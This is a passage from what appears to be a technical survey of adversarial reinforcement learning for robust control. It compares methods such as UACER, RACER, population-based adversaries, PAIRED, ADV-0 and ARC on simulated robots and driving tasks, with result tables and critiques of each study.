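Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, repaired a different part of the procedure. In current methods, each player usually has a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. The critic's estimates go out of date whenever the other player changes. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm under most of these methods, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overrating actions. UACER trains a larger group of critics and uses

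$$\text{mean of the estimates} + \beta \times \text{their standard deviation},$$

where $\beta$ starts at 1 and falls towards zero. If three critics estimate 10, 12 and 14, an action counts as 14 early in training and as 12 later. The protagonist therefore tries uncertain actions at first and relies on the average once it has more experience.

Wu and colleagues ran a fresh-adversary test on four simulated tasks, with five training runs per method. The table gives the protagonist's average return and the spread between runs. They built UACER on QARL, so the last two rows differ mainly in the critics.

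| Method | Pole swing-up, rare rewards | Walker-Run | Hopper-Hop | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 ± 183 | 258 ± 50 | 14 ± 16 | 268 ± 52 |
| MixedNE-LD | 0 ± 0 | 233 ± 42 | 15 ± 14 | 227 ± 54 |
| CAT | 0 ± 0 | 229 ± 24 | 10 ± 10 | 193 ± 14 |
| QARL | 111 ± 189 | 254 ± 47 | 9 ± 8 | 293 ± 42 |
| UACER | 335 ± 7 | 342 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | 313 ± 30 |

UACER's lead is large on every task except Cheetah-Run, where it is smaller than the spread between runs. Among the curricula, CAT scored below plain RARL on all four tasks, and QARL scored about the same as RARL on three. On the pole task, the protagonist earns a reward only when it comes close to succeeding, and two methods earned nothing in any run. Those zero scores could mean that the adversary stopped the protagonist from ever learning the task, or that the protagonist learned it and then lost to the new adversary. The team that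 developed UACER reported all these figures, and it may have tuned its own method more carefully than the others.

UACER's task rewards are exact opposites, but its training game is only approximately zero-sum because soft actor-critic also gives each player a bonus for keeping its actions random, without subtracting that bonus from the other player's reward. Such a bonus can change the protagonist's best strategy when actions affect later states, as they do here. DeepNash avoids this with its matching credits.

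*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* introduces RACER, a follow-up to UACER by the same five researchers. RACER returns to two critics and penalises differences between their estimates. When the estimates differ widely, the lower one can be far too low, and the protagonist then avoids good actions. On Walker-Run, the best penalty weight, 0.0001, raised the average return from 214 to 264. Weights of 0.001 and 0.01 gave 205 and 216. With five runs per setting and spreads of around 50, this irregular pattern is weak evidence that the penalty helps.

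RACER's other change makes the game semi-competitive, although the paper starts from the zero-sum definition. The adversary's reward becomes

$$r_2 = -(r_1 + R(s)),$$

where $R(s)$ grows as the protagonist gets closer to failure, for instance as a walker's torso sinks below a set height. The adversary thus loses points when the walker is about to fall, and so has a reason to ease off. The rewards sum to $-R(s)$ instead of zero, and both players influence the state, so the penalty is not an own-action term. On Walker-Run, this change gave higher and steadier returns during training than leaving the adversary's reward alone, while rewarding the adversary for attacking in risky states made training much worse.

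In RACER's own fresh-adversary test, the complete method scored 300 on Walker-Run and 310 on Cheetah-Run, ahead of QARL on both. The comparison leaves out UACER, whose published scores on these tasks are 342 and 313. At face value, UACER, the strictly competitive repair, did at least as well as RACER, the semi-competitive one. The two papers report identical figures for the older methods, but the UACER paper labels the spreads as standard errors and the RACER paper labels them as standard deviations. For five runs, a standard deviation is more than twice the standard error, so the correct label affects how much confidence to place in the smaller differences.

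### One extreme disturbance

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, use the example of a robot walking east in a strong wind to explain overfitting to one adversary. If the adversary always makes the wind blow from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops or comes from the south.

Randomising the adversary's actions does not solve the problem. Researchers usually randomise a continuous action by adding noise around an average. With little noise, the wind still comes mostly from one side and the robot can lean against it, and with a lot of noise, the gusts from north and south cancel out over a few steps. Neither amount of noise prepares the robot for a strong, steady wind that might come from either side. The adversary would have to choose a side at random and keep to it for the whole episode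 to do that. A mixed strategy over complete policies allows this, and the zero-sum equilibrium permits such mixtures, so the problem comes from the kind of adversary that researchers train.

Vinitsky and colleagues replace the single adversary with a population. Each episode uses one adversary, drawn at random, and no other adversary learns from it. If the robot leans north to counter one adversary, another can exploit this by blowing from the south. The adversaries differ only in their random starting parameters and the randomness of training. They all receive the negative of the protagonist's reward and never act together, so they amount to one adversary that picks a policy at random. The game therefore keeps its zero-sum guarantee, which adding a third player can destroy.

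To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues paired each protagonist with adversaries from other training runs. Protagonists trained with one adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against those from other runs. Protagonists trained with three did well against all the adversaries.

They then removed the adversaries and changed the simulated bodies. One set of tests varied the torso's mass and the overall friction. A second, held-out set gave different body parts different friction. The table shows average rewards over ten training runs. The last column shows results for domain randomisation, which trains without an adversary and draws a new mass and friction for each training episode from the same ranges as the first set of tests.

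| Body and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, first set | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, held-out set | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah, first set | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out set | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, first set | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
| Ant, held-out set | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

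On Hopper, training against a single adversary lowered the score in the first set by 7 per cent, while training against three raised it by 73 per cent. But the single adversary nearly doubled the score on the held-out set. On Ant, a four-legged body, the population of adversaries made little difference. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that a single adversary did better for Pinto and colleagues because Pinto's group had chosen by hand which parts of the body it could push.

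Domain randomisation performed best on Hopper and Ant but did badly on HalfCheetah, where the policy specialised in slippery ground and performed poorly on other surfaces. Training for average reward allows this, whereas an adversary would have exploited the weakness. When Vinitsky and colleagues moved the friction range upwards, domain randomisation became the most robust method on HalfCheetah too. It can therefore beat adversarial training if the designer knows what will vary and chooses the ranges well.

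Vinitsky and colleagues do not know why populations help. The population may approximate the mixed strategy needed in the wind example, or a larger group may be more likely to contain one strong adversary. A single adversary that receives a random number as input could also choose a side and keep to it, but they leave open whether that would work as well.

Adversaries from other runs have not trained against the protagonist they are paired with, so they are an easier test than a new adversary trained against it. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran the harder test on game-playing policies. They started from self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. Self-play in zero-sum games has produced programs that beat world champions at Go, so one might expect its policies to be robust.

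Gleave and colleagues showed in 2020 that policies trained by self-play may not be robust. In simulated two-player robot contests, they froze a self-play policy, the victim, and trained an adversary against it for 3 per cent as long as the self-play training. The adversary won with strange behaviour, such as falling over and curling into a ball when its job was to block the victim's way. Training the victim further against this adversary protected it from that one policy, but a newly trained adversary beat it again. The extra training also made the victim worse against ordinary opponents.

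Czempin and Gleave trained victims against populations instead. In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. Self-play victims trained for 25 million steps, and new adversaries needed fewer than 15 million on average to outperform them. Training against 80 opponents nearly doubled the steps an adversary needed. But each opponent trained for as long as the victim, so this defence took 81 times as much computation as self-play.

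Population training looked less effective against longer attacks. Adversaries trained for up to 50 million steps eventually outperformed the population-trained victims on average, while the average score of adversaries trained against self-play victims fell after 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that adversary training is less stable against self-play victims. A tester who kept only the final adversary would have judged self-play the more robust method, which is a reason to keep the most damaging adversary from the whole run.

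Their other game, Simple Push, needed a much smaller population. One player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other must infer it by watching. New adversaries could not exploit self-play victims until Czempin and Gleave added a channel for sending any of 50 meaningless signals. The best strategy is to ignore the signals, but adversaries learned to confuse the victim with them and nearly doubled the self-play score. Training with just two opponents removed most of this weakness, and adding more had no clear benefit. The number of opponents needed may therefore depend on how many distinct strategies a game allows, which a designer is unlikely to know in advance for a complex driving task.

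Czempin and Gleave also argue that victims trained in zero-sum games should be harder to exploit than victims trained in games where both players can gain. A victim trained in a game where both can gain may have learned to cooperate, and an adversary can exploit this. For example, a car trained among drivers who always give way may learn to pull out in front of them, and an adversary can then cause a crash just by not braking. In a zero-sum game the opponent never has a reason to give way, so the car has no reason to count on it. Czempin and Gleave tested only zero-sum victims, so they have not confirmed this difference experimentally. The argument applies to a semi-competitive driving game if the protagonist comes to depend on the adversary's restraint, as it does when it chooses road A in the two-road example.

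## Giving the adversary a second objective

An adversary that always applies the strongest disturbances it can may stop the protagonist from learning, so a designer may want to give it a second objective that favors weaker ones. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* tested this idea on a simulated car by rewarding the adversary for keeping its disturbances below their limit.

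### A bonus for staying below the limit

The car starts at 10 metres per second in the middle lane of a straight three-lane road with no other traffic. The simulator picks a target lane at random, and the protagonist has to reach it, or stay in it if the car is already there. Twenty times a second, for at most 10 seconds, the protagonist chooses an acceleration of up to 3 m/s² in either direction and a steering angle of up to 20 degrees. The adversary can alter each command by up to 20 per cent of its maximum, which is 0.6 m/s² for acceleration and 4 degrees for steering.

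At each step, the protagonist earns 3 points if it is within 5 centimetres of the centre of its target lane, and less the further away it is. It gains or loses up to half a point for its speed, and it loses fractions of a point for steering hard, accelerating hard or pointing more than 45 degrees away from the road. It can earn at most 3.5 points in one step. If it leaves the road, it gets −5 and the drive ends.

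The zero-sum adversary receives the negative of this reward, and the semi-competitive one adds its bonus of 3 points for each disturbance below the limit. Ma and colleagues trained a protagonist against each kind of adversary with RARL, and again with neural fictitious self-play, a method that Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016. In RARL, each player trains against the other's latest policy. In neural fictitious self-play, each player trains against the other's average past behaviour, which takes two networks per player:

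1. Train the protagonist's first network, its best response, against the adversary's average policy. Store the states it meets and the actions it takes in a buffer that keeps a sample of its whole history.
2. Train the protagonist's second network to imitate the actions in the buffer. This network is the protagonist's average policy.
3. Do the same for the adversary, training its best response against the protagonist's average policy.
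4. Repeat.

If the adversary pushes left for half of its training and right for the other half, its average policy does some of each, so the protagonist can't rely on leaning one way. In theory, the average policies approach an equilibrium in zero-sum games, but the best result in this experiment came from the nonzero-sum game, which the theory doesn't cover. The theory also concerns the protagonist's average network, whereas Ma and colleagues used its best-response network in the test against a new adversary.

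They compared the four adversarially trained policies with a baseline trained without disturbances, running each policy 500 times per test:

- **Random disturbances.** The disturbances came from a distribution that placed more and more of them near the limit. The policy from the nonzero-sum game with fictitious self-play never crashed. The baseline was nearly as safe, but its reward fell fastest as the disturbances grew.
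- **A new adversary.** The same nonzero-sum policy again never crashed, and it kept a reward of about 400 out of a possible 700. The baseline started without crashes and got worse quickly as the new adversary learned.
- **Slower steering.** The steering angle could change by at most 4.5 degrees per step, roughly as in a real test vehicle, and the simulator added random disturbances.
- **A different car.** The distance from the centre of mass to each axle varied between 0.5 and 2.5 metres, again with random disturbances.

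In the last two tests, the nonzero-sum policy from fictitious self-play crashed less often than the baseline but earned slightly less reward. Most of the other adversarially trained policies crashed more often than the baseline and earned less reward. The bonus therefore helped on every test only when combined with fictitious self-play, and fictitious self-play without the bonus did not improve on ordinary training.

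### What the bonus actually rewards

Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the protagonist drives so badly early in training that weak and strong disturbances do similar harm, so the adversary chooses weak ones and collects the bonus. As the protagonist improves, weak disturbances stop working, and the adversary has to give up some of the bonus to do harm. The difficulty therefore rises with the protagonist's skill.

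The published reward only partly fits this account, because the bonus is all or nothing. A steering error of 3.9 degrees earns 3 points and one of 4 degrees earns none, although they do almost the same harm. The adversary draws its actions from a normal distribution, and this randomness pushes it further below the limit. If the standard deviation is 1 degree, an adversary that aims for 4 degrees stays below the limit half the time and earns 1.5 points on average. Aiming for 3 degrees earns about 2.5 points, aiming for 2 earns 2.9, and aiming for 0 earns 3. Aiming below 2 degrees therefore gains almost nothing more, so the bonus discourages disturbances at the limit but does little to reward small ones. If the randomness shrinks during training, the adversary can move back up towards the limit without losing any of the bonus.

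The second objective also changes what the adversary gains from a crash. Against a perfectly driven car, the zero-sum adversary loses 3.5 points per step, so a crash earns it 5 points and stops the losses. With both bonuses, the adversary earns at least 2.5 points per step while the car stays on the road. A crash earns it at most 11 points, including that step's bonuses, and ends the drive. Five more steps on the road, which take a quarter of a second, earn it at least 12.5 points if later rewards are barely discounted. For nearly the whole drive, the adversary therefore does better by keeping the car on the road and making it drive badly. This published experiment thus has the early-termination problem, which Ma and colleagues do not discuss.

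The adversary may therefore have been weak. Fictitious self-play could have weakened it further, because the average policy also outputs a single-peaked normal distribution. If the adversary pushed 4 degrees left in half of its history and 4 degrees right in the other half, the best-fitting normal distribution would be centred on zero. Pushes drawn from it would largely cancel out, like the noisy gusts in the earlier wind example. The most successful protagonist would then have practised against the mildest of the four adversaries. Ma and colleagues plot rewards and collision rates but not the disturbances, so we cannot tell from their results whether this happened. Training against random pushes, or against a zero-sum adversary with half the force, would have helped to check.

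The failure of the other three policies is also weaker evidence against the zero-sum game than it seems. Each protagonist started as a copy of the baseline taken after 5,000 of the baseline's 15,000 updates. If the reported batch sizes count simulation steps, as they normally do in the software Ma and colleagues used, the baseline then trained for another 40 million steps and each protagonist for only 8 million. Each protagonist update used 400 steps, or two full drives, compared with 4,000 for the baseline. Such noisy updates could harm a policy whatever its opponent's reward. Ma and colleagues also chose the bonus of 3 after trying several values, and they report only one policy per method, whereas Pinto and colleagues trained 50. The experiment therefore shows that one semi-competitive policy drove well, but not that the second objective was the reason.

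### A reward for falls and a charge for each attack

A second objective can also make the adversary more hostile. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Their adversary can distort the robot's sensor readings, its map of the terrain, its commands and the torque of its joints. At every step it decides whether to attack and how. It receives

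$$r_2 = -r_1 + R_{\text{fall}} - \lambda b,$$

where $R_{\text{fall}}$ is large when the robot falls, tilts, rotates quickly or moves up or down, $b$ is 1 if the adversary attacks and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the charge for an attack.

The reward for instability directs the adversary towards making the robot fall. A purely zero-sum adversary could also lower the robot's reward by making it walk at slightly the wrong speed. Zhang, Cao and colleagues give a different reason for leaving the zero-sum game. They argue that a zero-sum attacker may stop improving, leaving the robot robust only to a weak adversary.

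Their method for preventing this comes from *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which studied attacks on a fixed victim policy. Gleave and colleagues had trained attackers to maximise their own reward. In a zero-sum game this also minimises the victim's reward, but many games give both players the same reward for a draw, or add small rewards for natural movement or collecting resources. An attacker can then raise its own reward without lowering the victim's. Guo and colleagues instead trained the attacker to maximise its own expected reward minus the victim's, and derived an update that, in theory, never lowers this difference. In the strategy game StarCraft II, their attacker won 98 per cent of its games, compared with 31 per cent for the earlier method.

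That is strong evidence for including the victim's loss in the attacker's objective, but it is little evidence against zero-sum games. If the attacker's reward is already $-r_1$, subtracting the victim's reward again gives $-2r_1$, which doesn't change the best attack. The weakness that Guo and colleagues repaired arises because a game is not zero-sum, so it gives no reason to expect a zero-sum attacker to be weak.

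The robot experiments don't test the argument either, since they include no zero-sum adversary. They compare the method with training in undisturbed conditions, with domain randomisation, and with an adversary that attacks at every step. On the real robot, each policy attempted each kind of terrain 20 times, with these success rates:

| Training | Slopes | Stairs | Gravel | Sand | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
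| Domain randomisation | 55% | 45% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Adversary with a charge per attack | 90% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 95% |

Over all the terrains, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, compared with 64 of 100 for the policy trained with domain randomisation. Domain randomisation drew from the same range of disturbances as the adversary, so the gain probably came from choosing the disturbances well. In simulation without disturbances, the adversarially trained policy also followed speed commands slightly better, with an average error of 0.195 metres per second instead of 0.206.

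The comparison with the constant attacker gives the clearest evidence about the second objective. As Zhang, Cao and colleagues allowed larger disturbances, policies trained against the constant attacker lost more reward than those trained against the selective one. Without disturbances, the policies trained against the constant attacker did worse than those trained with domain randomisation. According to the researchers, a constant attack teaches the robot to move defensively all the time. The selective adversary left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked as it stepped onto the stairs.

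The trained policy performed best when $\lambda$, which sets the adversary's penalty for attacking, was about 0.1, in tests ranging from 0.001 to 10. With smaller penalties the adversary attacked too often, and with larger ones it attacked too rarely for the robot to learn much. However, a designer could include the same penalty in a zero-sum game by adding an equal amount to the protagonist's reward, so these results support penalizing attacks more than they support using a nonzero-sum game.

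### Harm per unit of disturbance

A designer who charges for disturbance has to choose the price. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, avoid this choice by using a ratio. Their method, CoDRA, adds up the controller's cost over an episode and divides it by the total squared disturbance. The controller tries to lower the ratio and the adversary tries to raise it. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference,

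$$\ln(\text{total cost}) - \ln(\text{total squared disturbance}).$$

The game Lee and Lee train is semi-competitive, although they call it zero-sum. It would be zero-sum if both players used the whole expression, but in training only the adversary does. The controller can affect the second term by changing which states the adversary meets, but Lee and Lee ignore this effect when they compute the controller's update, so the controller minimizes only the ordinary cost. This is much like the mixed design in $H_\infty$ control, where only the adversary is penalized for disturbance. The omission may even help, because a controller that took the whole ratio into account could improve its score by inducing the adversary to push harder, which is no use against real wind.

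The ratio has a less welcome property. Suppose the controller's cost is $a$ without any disturbance, and each unit of squared disturbance adds $b$. With a total squared disturbance of $D$, the ratio is

$$\frac{a + bD}{D} = b + \frac{a}{D},$$

which is largest when $D$ is close to zero. An adversary that maximised it exactly would hardly push at all. Lee and Lee's implementation adds 1 to both denominators in the adversary's update to keep them away from zero. In this example, the adversary then pushes harder whenever $b$ is greater than $a+1$ and eases off whenever it is smaller, whatever the current size of the disturbance. The method has no price to tune, but the balance still depends on the units in which the designer measures cost and force.

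The calculation changes if a slightly larger push makes the system fall over, because the cost then rises much faster than the squared disturbance. This may be why CoDRA worked best on a double pendulum, two linked poles balanced on a cart, where a fall ends the episode and adds a penalty of 10 points. Lee and Lee trained 20 controllers per method, then tested them without the adversary under a constant sideways force. The table shows average costs (lower is better).

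| Constant force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random force) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random force) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, CoDRA's controllers fell in 8 per cent of episodes, while those of the main comparison methods fell in at least 54 per cent. The advantage nearly disappeared at a force of 6, beyond the adversary's training limit of 5.

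On a single pendulum, where falling did not end the episode, RARL had a lower cost than CoDRA both without a disturbance (0.59 against 1.91) and under the largest force (28.5 against 34.1). CoDRA did better than RARL in the worst combination of pole and cart masses, but domain randomisation did better than both.

The "random force" controllers trained with random pushes instead of a learned adversary, a comparison missing from Pinto and colleagues' experiments. On the double pendulum, these controllers had lower costs than RARL's at forces up to 2 and for eight of nine combinations of masses. Training with random pushes can therefore work better than training against a zero-sum adversary, though CoDRA's learned adversary worked better still on this task. CoDRA and RARL also used different update schedules, so the difference between them may not come from the objective alone. Lee and Lee tested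 the finished controllers with a constant force, which is a fair test of steady wind, but they did not estimate the worst case by training a new adversary against each controller.

### Staying close to natural traffic

A small disturbance can still be unrealistic. A car that swerves by a metre for no reason moves only slightly, but drivers rarely do it, whereas they often brake hard. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, in which the adversary controls other traffic and pays a penalty for behaviour that is unlikely in real driving. It minimises

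$$J_1 + \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{adversary's traffic} \,\|\, \text{natural traffic}).$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\tau$ sets its weight. The best adversary chooses each manoeuvre with probability proportional to the manoeuvre's probability in natural traffic multiplied by $e^{-J_1/\tau}$.

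In a constructed example, another car in natural traffic stays in its lane 99 per cent of the time and cuts in 1 per cent of the time. The protagonist's return is 50 if the car stays in its lane and 40 if it cuts in. The adversary cuts in 7 per cent of the time at $\tau = 5$, 60 per cent at $\tau = 2$ and nearly always at $\tau = 1$. A manoeuvre that never occurs in natural traffic has a probability of zero at any $\tau$.

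ADV-0 approximates this adversary with a network already trained on recorded drives to predict traffic. For each scene, the network proposes several paths for the other car. A quick geometric calculation uses the protagonist's recent driving in that scene to estimate how it would fare against each path. Training then makes the more harmful paths more likely, while the penalty keeps the network close to its original predictions. The protagonist can train against the resulting traffic with any ordinary reinforcement learning method.

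The paper analyses this as a regularized zero-sum game in which the penalty counts as a gain for the protagonist, although the protagonist's actual training omits the penalty. Omitting it doesn't change the protagonist's best response as long as the adversary chooses a complete path at the start of each scene, because the protagonist cannot influence the map or the starting positions. The penalty is then an own-action term, so the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one. The value of the zero-sum game guarantees the protagonist a good return against natural traffic and progressively less against rarer behaviour.

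The paper's formal results are weaker than they seem. Its convergence proof applies the penalty at every step and lets the adversary reply after the protagonist has picked a single action. In the bracing game, where a car prepares for a gust from the left or right, this order would give the car a payoff close to 0 when $\tau$ is small, although randomising guarantees it ½. A second theorem gives a lower bound on the protagonist's return in real traffic. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound subtracts about 140 times the largest possible value, multiplied by the square root of the average divergence. For a task with positive returns, the bound is useful only if that divergence is below about 0.00005.

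The experiments are more informative. They used recorded traffic scenes in a driving simulator. The table shows the percentage of drives that ended in a crash, averaged over six learning algorithms with five runs each. CAT in the table is an earlier driving method whose attacker aims for collisions, and is unrelated to the curriculum method of the same name.

| Trained against | Recorded traffic | Rule-based attacks | Average of five tests |
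|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 26.1 | 27.9 |
| ADV-0 without updates to the traffic network | 16.7 | 23.9 | 25.8 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 21.7 | 24.0 |

ADV-0's policies crashed least in all five tests, including those with attacks from other methods, and earned the highest return in recorded traffic. The rule-based attacks were the most damaging, causing a trained driver to crash in 70 per cent of scenes, compared with 41 per cent for ADV-0's attacks. Yet policies trained against these rule-based attacks crashed more often than ADV-0's policies in every test, even when facing the same attacks they had trained against.

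Changing the temperature used to select among the proposed paths led to a similar conclusion. Always choosing the most harmful path and choosing almost at random both gave worse policies than a moderate temperature.

ADV-0 and the humanoid study take opposite approaches to the rest of the adversary's reward. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* argues that an attacker that seeks only collisions misses other failures, and its own attackers made cars stall at junctions or leave their route. In the humanoid study, Zhang, Cao and colleagues added a term that focuses their adversary on falls. Neither study tried the other's reward, but each reward may suit its task, because a fall ends almost everything a walking robot is trying to do, while a car can fail in many ways without crashing.

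### Tasks that another agent can solve

Realistic conditions can still be impossible. If an adversary designs mazes and earns the negative of the protagonist's reward, it can wall off the exit, and the protagonist then learns nothing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, prevent this by adding a third learner, the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes. The adversary's reward is the protagonist's regret,

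$$\text{antagonist's return} - \text{protagonist's return}.$$

Regret here compares two agents on the same task, whereas earlier it compared a player's results with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In a maze with no exit, both agents score zero, so the adversary gets no reward. Its reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. As the protagonist learns to solve easy mazes, the adversary has to find harder ones, which produces a curriculum without anyone setting a schedule by hand. Dennis and colleagues call the method PAIRED.

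Impossible tasks also make the ordinary worst-case objective useless for comparing policies. If one maze has no exit, every policy has a worst-case score of zero. Regret on that maze is also zero for every policy, so worst-case regret depends only on the other mazes.

Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose every success scores between 8 and 10, every failure scores between 0 and 2, and some policy succeeds at every solvable task. That policy's regret is at most 2, because its score and the best possible score are always in the same range. A policy that fails a solvable task has a regret of at least 6. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret therefore succeeds at every solvable task. The guarantee requires the gap between success and failure to be wider than the range of scores within each, and it requires a single policy that can succeed at every solvable task.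 It doesn't hold when different tasks need incompatible policies.

The game that regret creates is still close to zero-sum, even though regret looks like a second objective for the adversary. The protagonist cannot affect the antagonist's return on a given maze, so its best responses are the same whether it maximises its own return or minimises regret. If the adversary and antagonist count as one player, that player and the protagonist are playing a zero-sum game over regret. The guarantee does change, because it now limits how far the protagonist falls short of what was achievable instead of ensuring a minimum return. A driving policy could have low regret on an icy road and still crash there, if no other policy would have done better.

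In practice, the antagonist only approximates the best possible policy. If neither it nor the protagonist can solve a maze, the adversary gets no reward for that maze, even though a better agent could solve it. Dennis and colleagues report that PAIRED's protagonists did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained on random mazes or against a worst-case adversary.

### Rational adversaries

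All of these methods let the designer shape the adversary's behaviour freely. That is reasonable when the adversary represents wind or a steering error. But if it represents another driver, that driver has goals, and an adversary that ignores them can ruin the training.

In the earlier example of two cars on a narrow lane, the drivers get 1 each if both pull over to their left or both to their right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the adversary can also ram the other car, which gives each driver −1. An adversary that minimises the protagonist's reward will always ram. The protagonist then gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing about passing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a game of this kind to explain self-sabotage, in which an adversary acts against its own interests to harm its partner.

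Their solution is to constrain the adversary to policies that are a best response, by its own reward, to some policy the other player might have. Ramming is never a best response here, but pulling over to either side is, because it is the right choice with a partner who does the same. The adversary can therefore pull over to whichever side the protagonist uses less often. The protagonist does best by choosing each side half the time, which earns ½ against any adversary that satisfies the constraint. In a zero-sum game the constraint changes nothing, because the most harmful policy is already the adversary's best response to the protagonist.

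Checking directly whether a policy is a best response to anything would be difficult. Lauffer and colleagues avoid this by adding another learner, the manipulator, which plays the protagonist's role in a separate copy of the game:

1. The adversary practises with the manipulator and learns only to raise its own reward. This keeps it rational.
2. The manipulator looks ahead to how the adversary's policy will change after this practice. It adjusts its own behaviour so that the changed adversary will do more harm when it meets the protagonist.
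3. The protagonist trains against the adversary as usual.
4. After training, the designer discards the manipulator.

In the lane example, the adversary learns to pull over to the left because the manipulator always does. If the protagonist always pulls over to the right, the adversary will block it without having learned to cause harm for its own sake.

Lauffer and colleagues applied the method to a simplified version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together in a small kitchen. A policy trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a sensible partner found by the method. The policy relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the new partner moved anticlockwise, so they kept blocking each other. An unconstrained adversary could have lowered the score by not cooking, but that would not have revealed a flaw the designer could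 fix.

They also trained policies for a game in which two players score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. The table shows each policy's average reward at the end of training and against two new rational adversaries, one that minimised the policy's reward and one that maximised the policy's regret.

| Training method | End of training | Lowest reward | Highest regret |
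|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED with a rational adversary | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Ordinary adversarial training failed completely because the adversary did not collect coins, and the constraint fixed this. Whether the resulting policies were more robust than self-play depends on the test. Self-play did best against the adversary that minimised reward but very badly against the one that maximised regret. The first test alone would have given a designer no reason to use an adversary. Every policy scored zero against an unconstrained adversary, since no policy can match coins with a partner that collects none.

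The constraint is useful only if the designer can specify what the other player wants. Wind has no reward, so the constraint can't rule out any gust as irrational. Another driver usually wants to arrive safely, which rules out ramming but still allows braking sharply to avoid something the protagonist hasn't seen. The resulting policy is prepared for drivers who pursue their own goals, but has no guarantee against one who is trying to cause a crash.

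## Giving the protagonist a second objective

A protagonist trained only to withstand its adversary may become overly cautious or lose the ability to act well in ordinary conditions. A second objective, such as staying close to its original way of driving, can counter this. In one respect this is safer than giving the adversary a second objective, because it keeps part of the zero-sum guarantee.

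In the constructed bracing game, the car earns 1 if it braces for the side the gust comes from, and the adversary earns 1 if it doesn't. Suppose the car also earns ½ for bracing left, which is more comfortable. The adversary's payoffs don't change, so at equilibrium the car still braces left half the time, and the adversary can't gain by favouring one side. The car therefore braces correctly half the time whatever a new adversary does. The bonus changes only the training adversary's behaviour: it pushes from the left a quarter of the time instead of half. If the comfort bonus is 2, the car always braces left, the adversary always pushes from the right, and the car never braces correctly.

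Write $J$ for the return from the main task, here bracing correctly. If the adversary's return is $-J$, the earlier guarantee against any other adversary $\nu$ still holds for $J$ at an equilibrium $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$:

$$J(\mu^*,\nu) \ge J(\mu^*,\nu^*).$$

Whether the training result accurately measures the worst case depends only on the adversary's reward. The protagonist's extra objective can lower the guaranteed level, as the bonus of 2 lowers it from ½ to 0, but the training result still measures the worst case accurately. It did not when the adversary had the bonus.

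### Adversarially Robust Control

*ARC*, short for Adversarially Robust Control, applies this idea to a car following another on a highway. The protagonist controls only the gas and brake pedals, with a single number between −1 and 1. It observes its own speed, its speed relative to the car ahead, and its time headway, which is the distance to that car divided by its own speed. At 30 metres per second, a headway of 2 seconds is 60 metres. The protagonist starts as a small neural network trained to imitate the simulator's default driver, which keeps a headway of 2 seconds.

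The adversary drives the car in front. At each step its reward is 1 divided by the headway, capped at 100, so it gets 0.5 at a headway of 2 seconds and 100 just before a crash. Its speed must stay between 12 and 30 m/s, and it cannot brake harder than 6 m/s². Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden chose these limits so that a good driver behind it could avoid every crash.

The protagonist minimises

$$-\mathcal{L}_A + \lambda\,|a - a_0|,$$

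where $\mathcal{L}_A$ is the adversary's own training loss, $a$ is the protagonist's pedal action, and $a_0$ is what the original policy would have done in the same state. The second part is the distillation loss. Distillation usually means training a small network to copy a larger one, but here its purpose is to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

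*ARC* sets $\lambda$ to 50,000, so moving the pedal by 0.01 adds a penalty of 500. Because the penalty is proportional to the change, the best action in a given state is exactly the original one unless the adversary's loss rises faster than 50,000 per unit of pedal. A squared penalty would let the action shift slightly even if the loss rose slowly. A neural network can only approximate this behavior, since an update for one state also changes its output in others.

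Training goes as follows:

1. Train adversaries against the frozen original policy.
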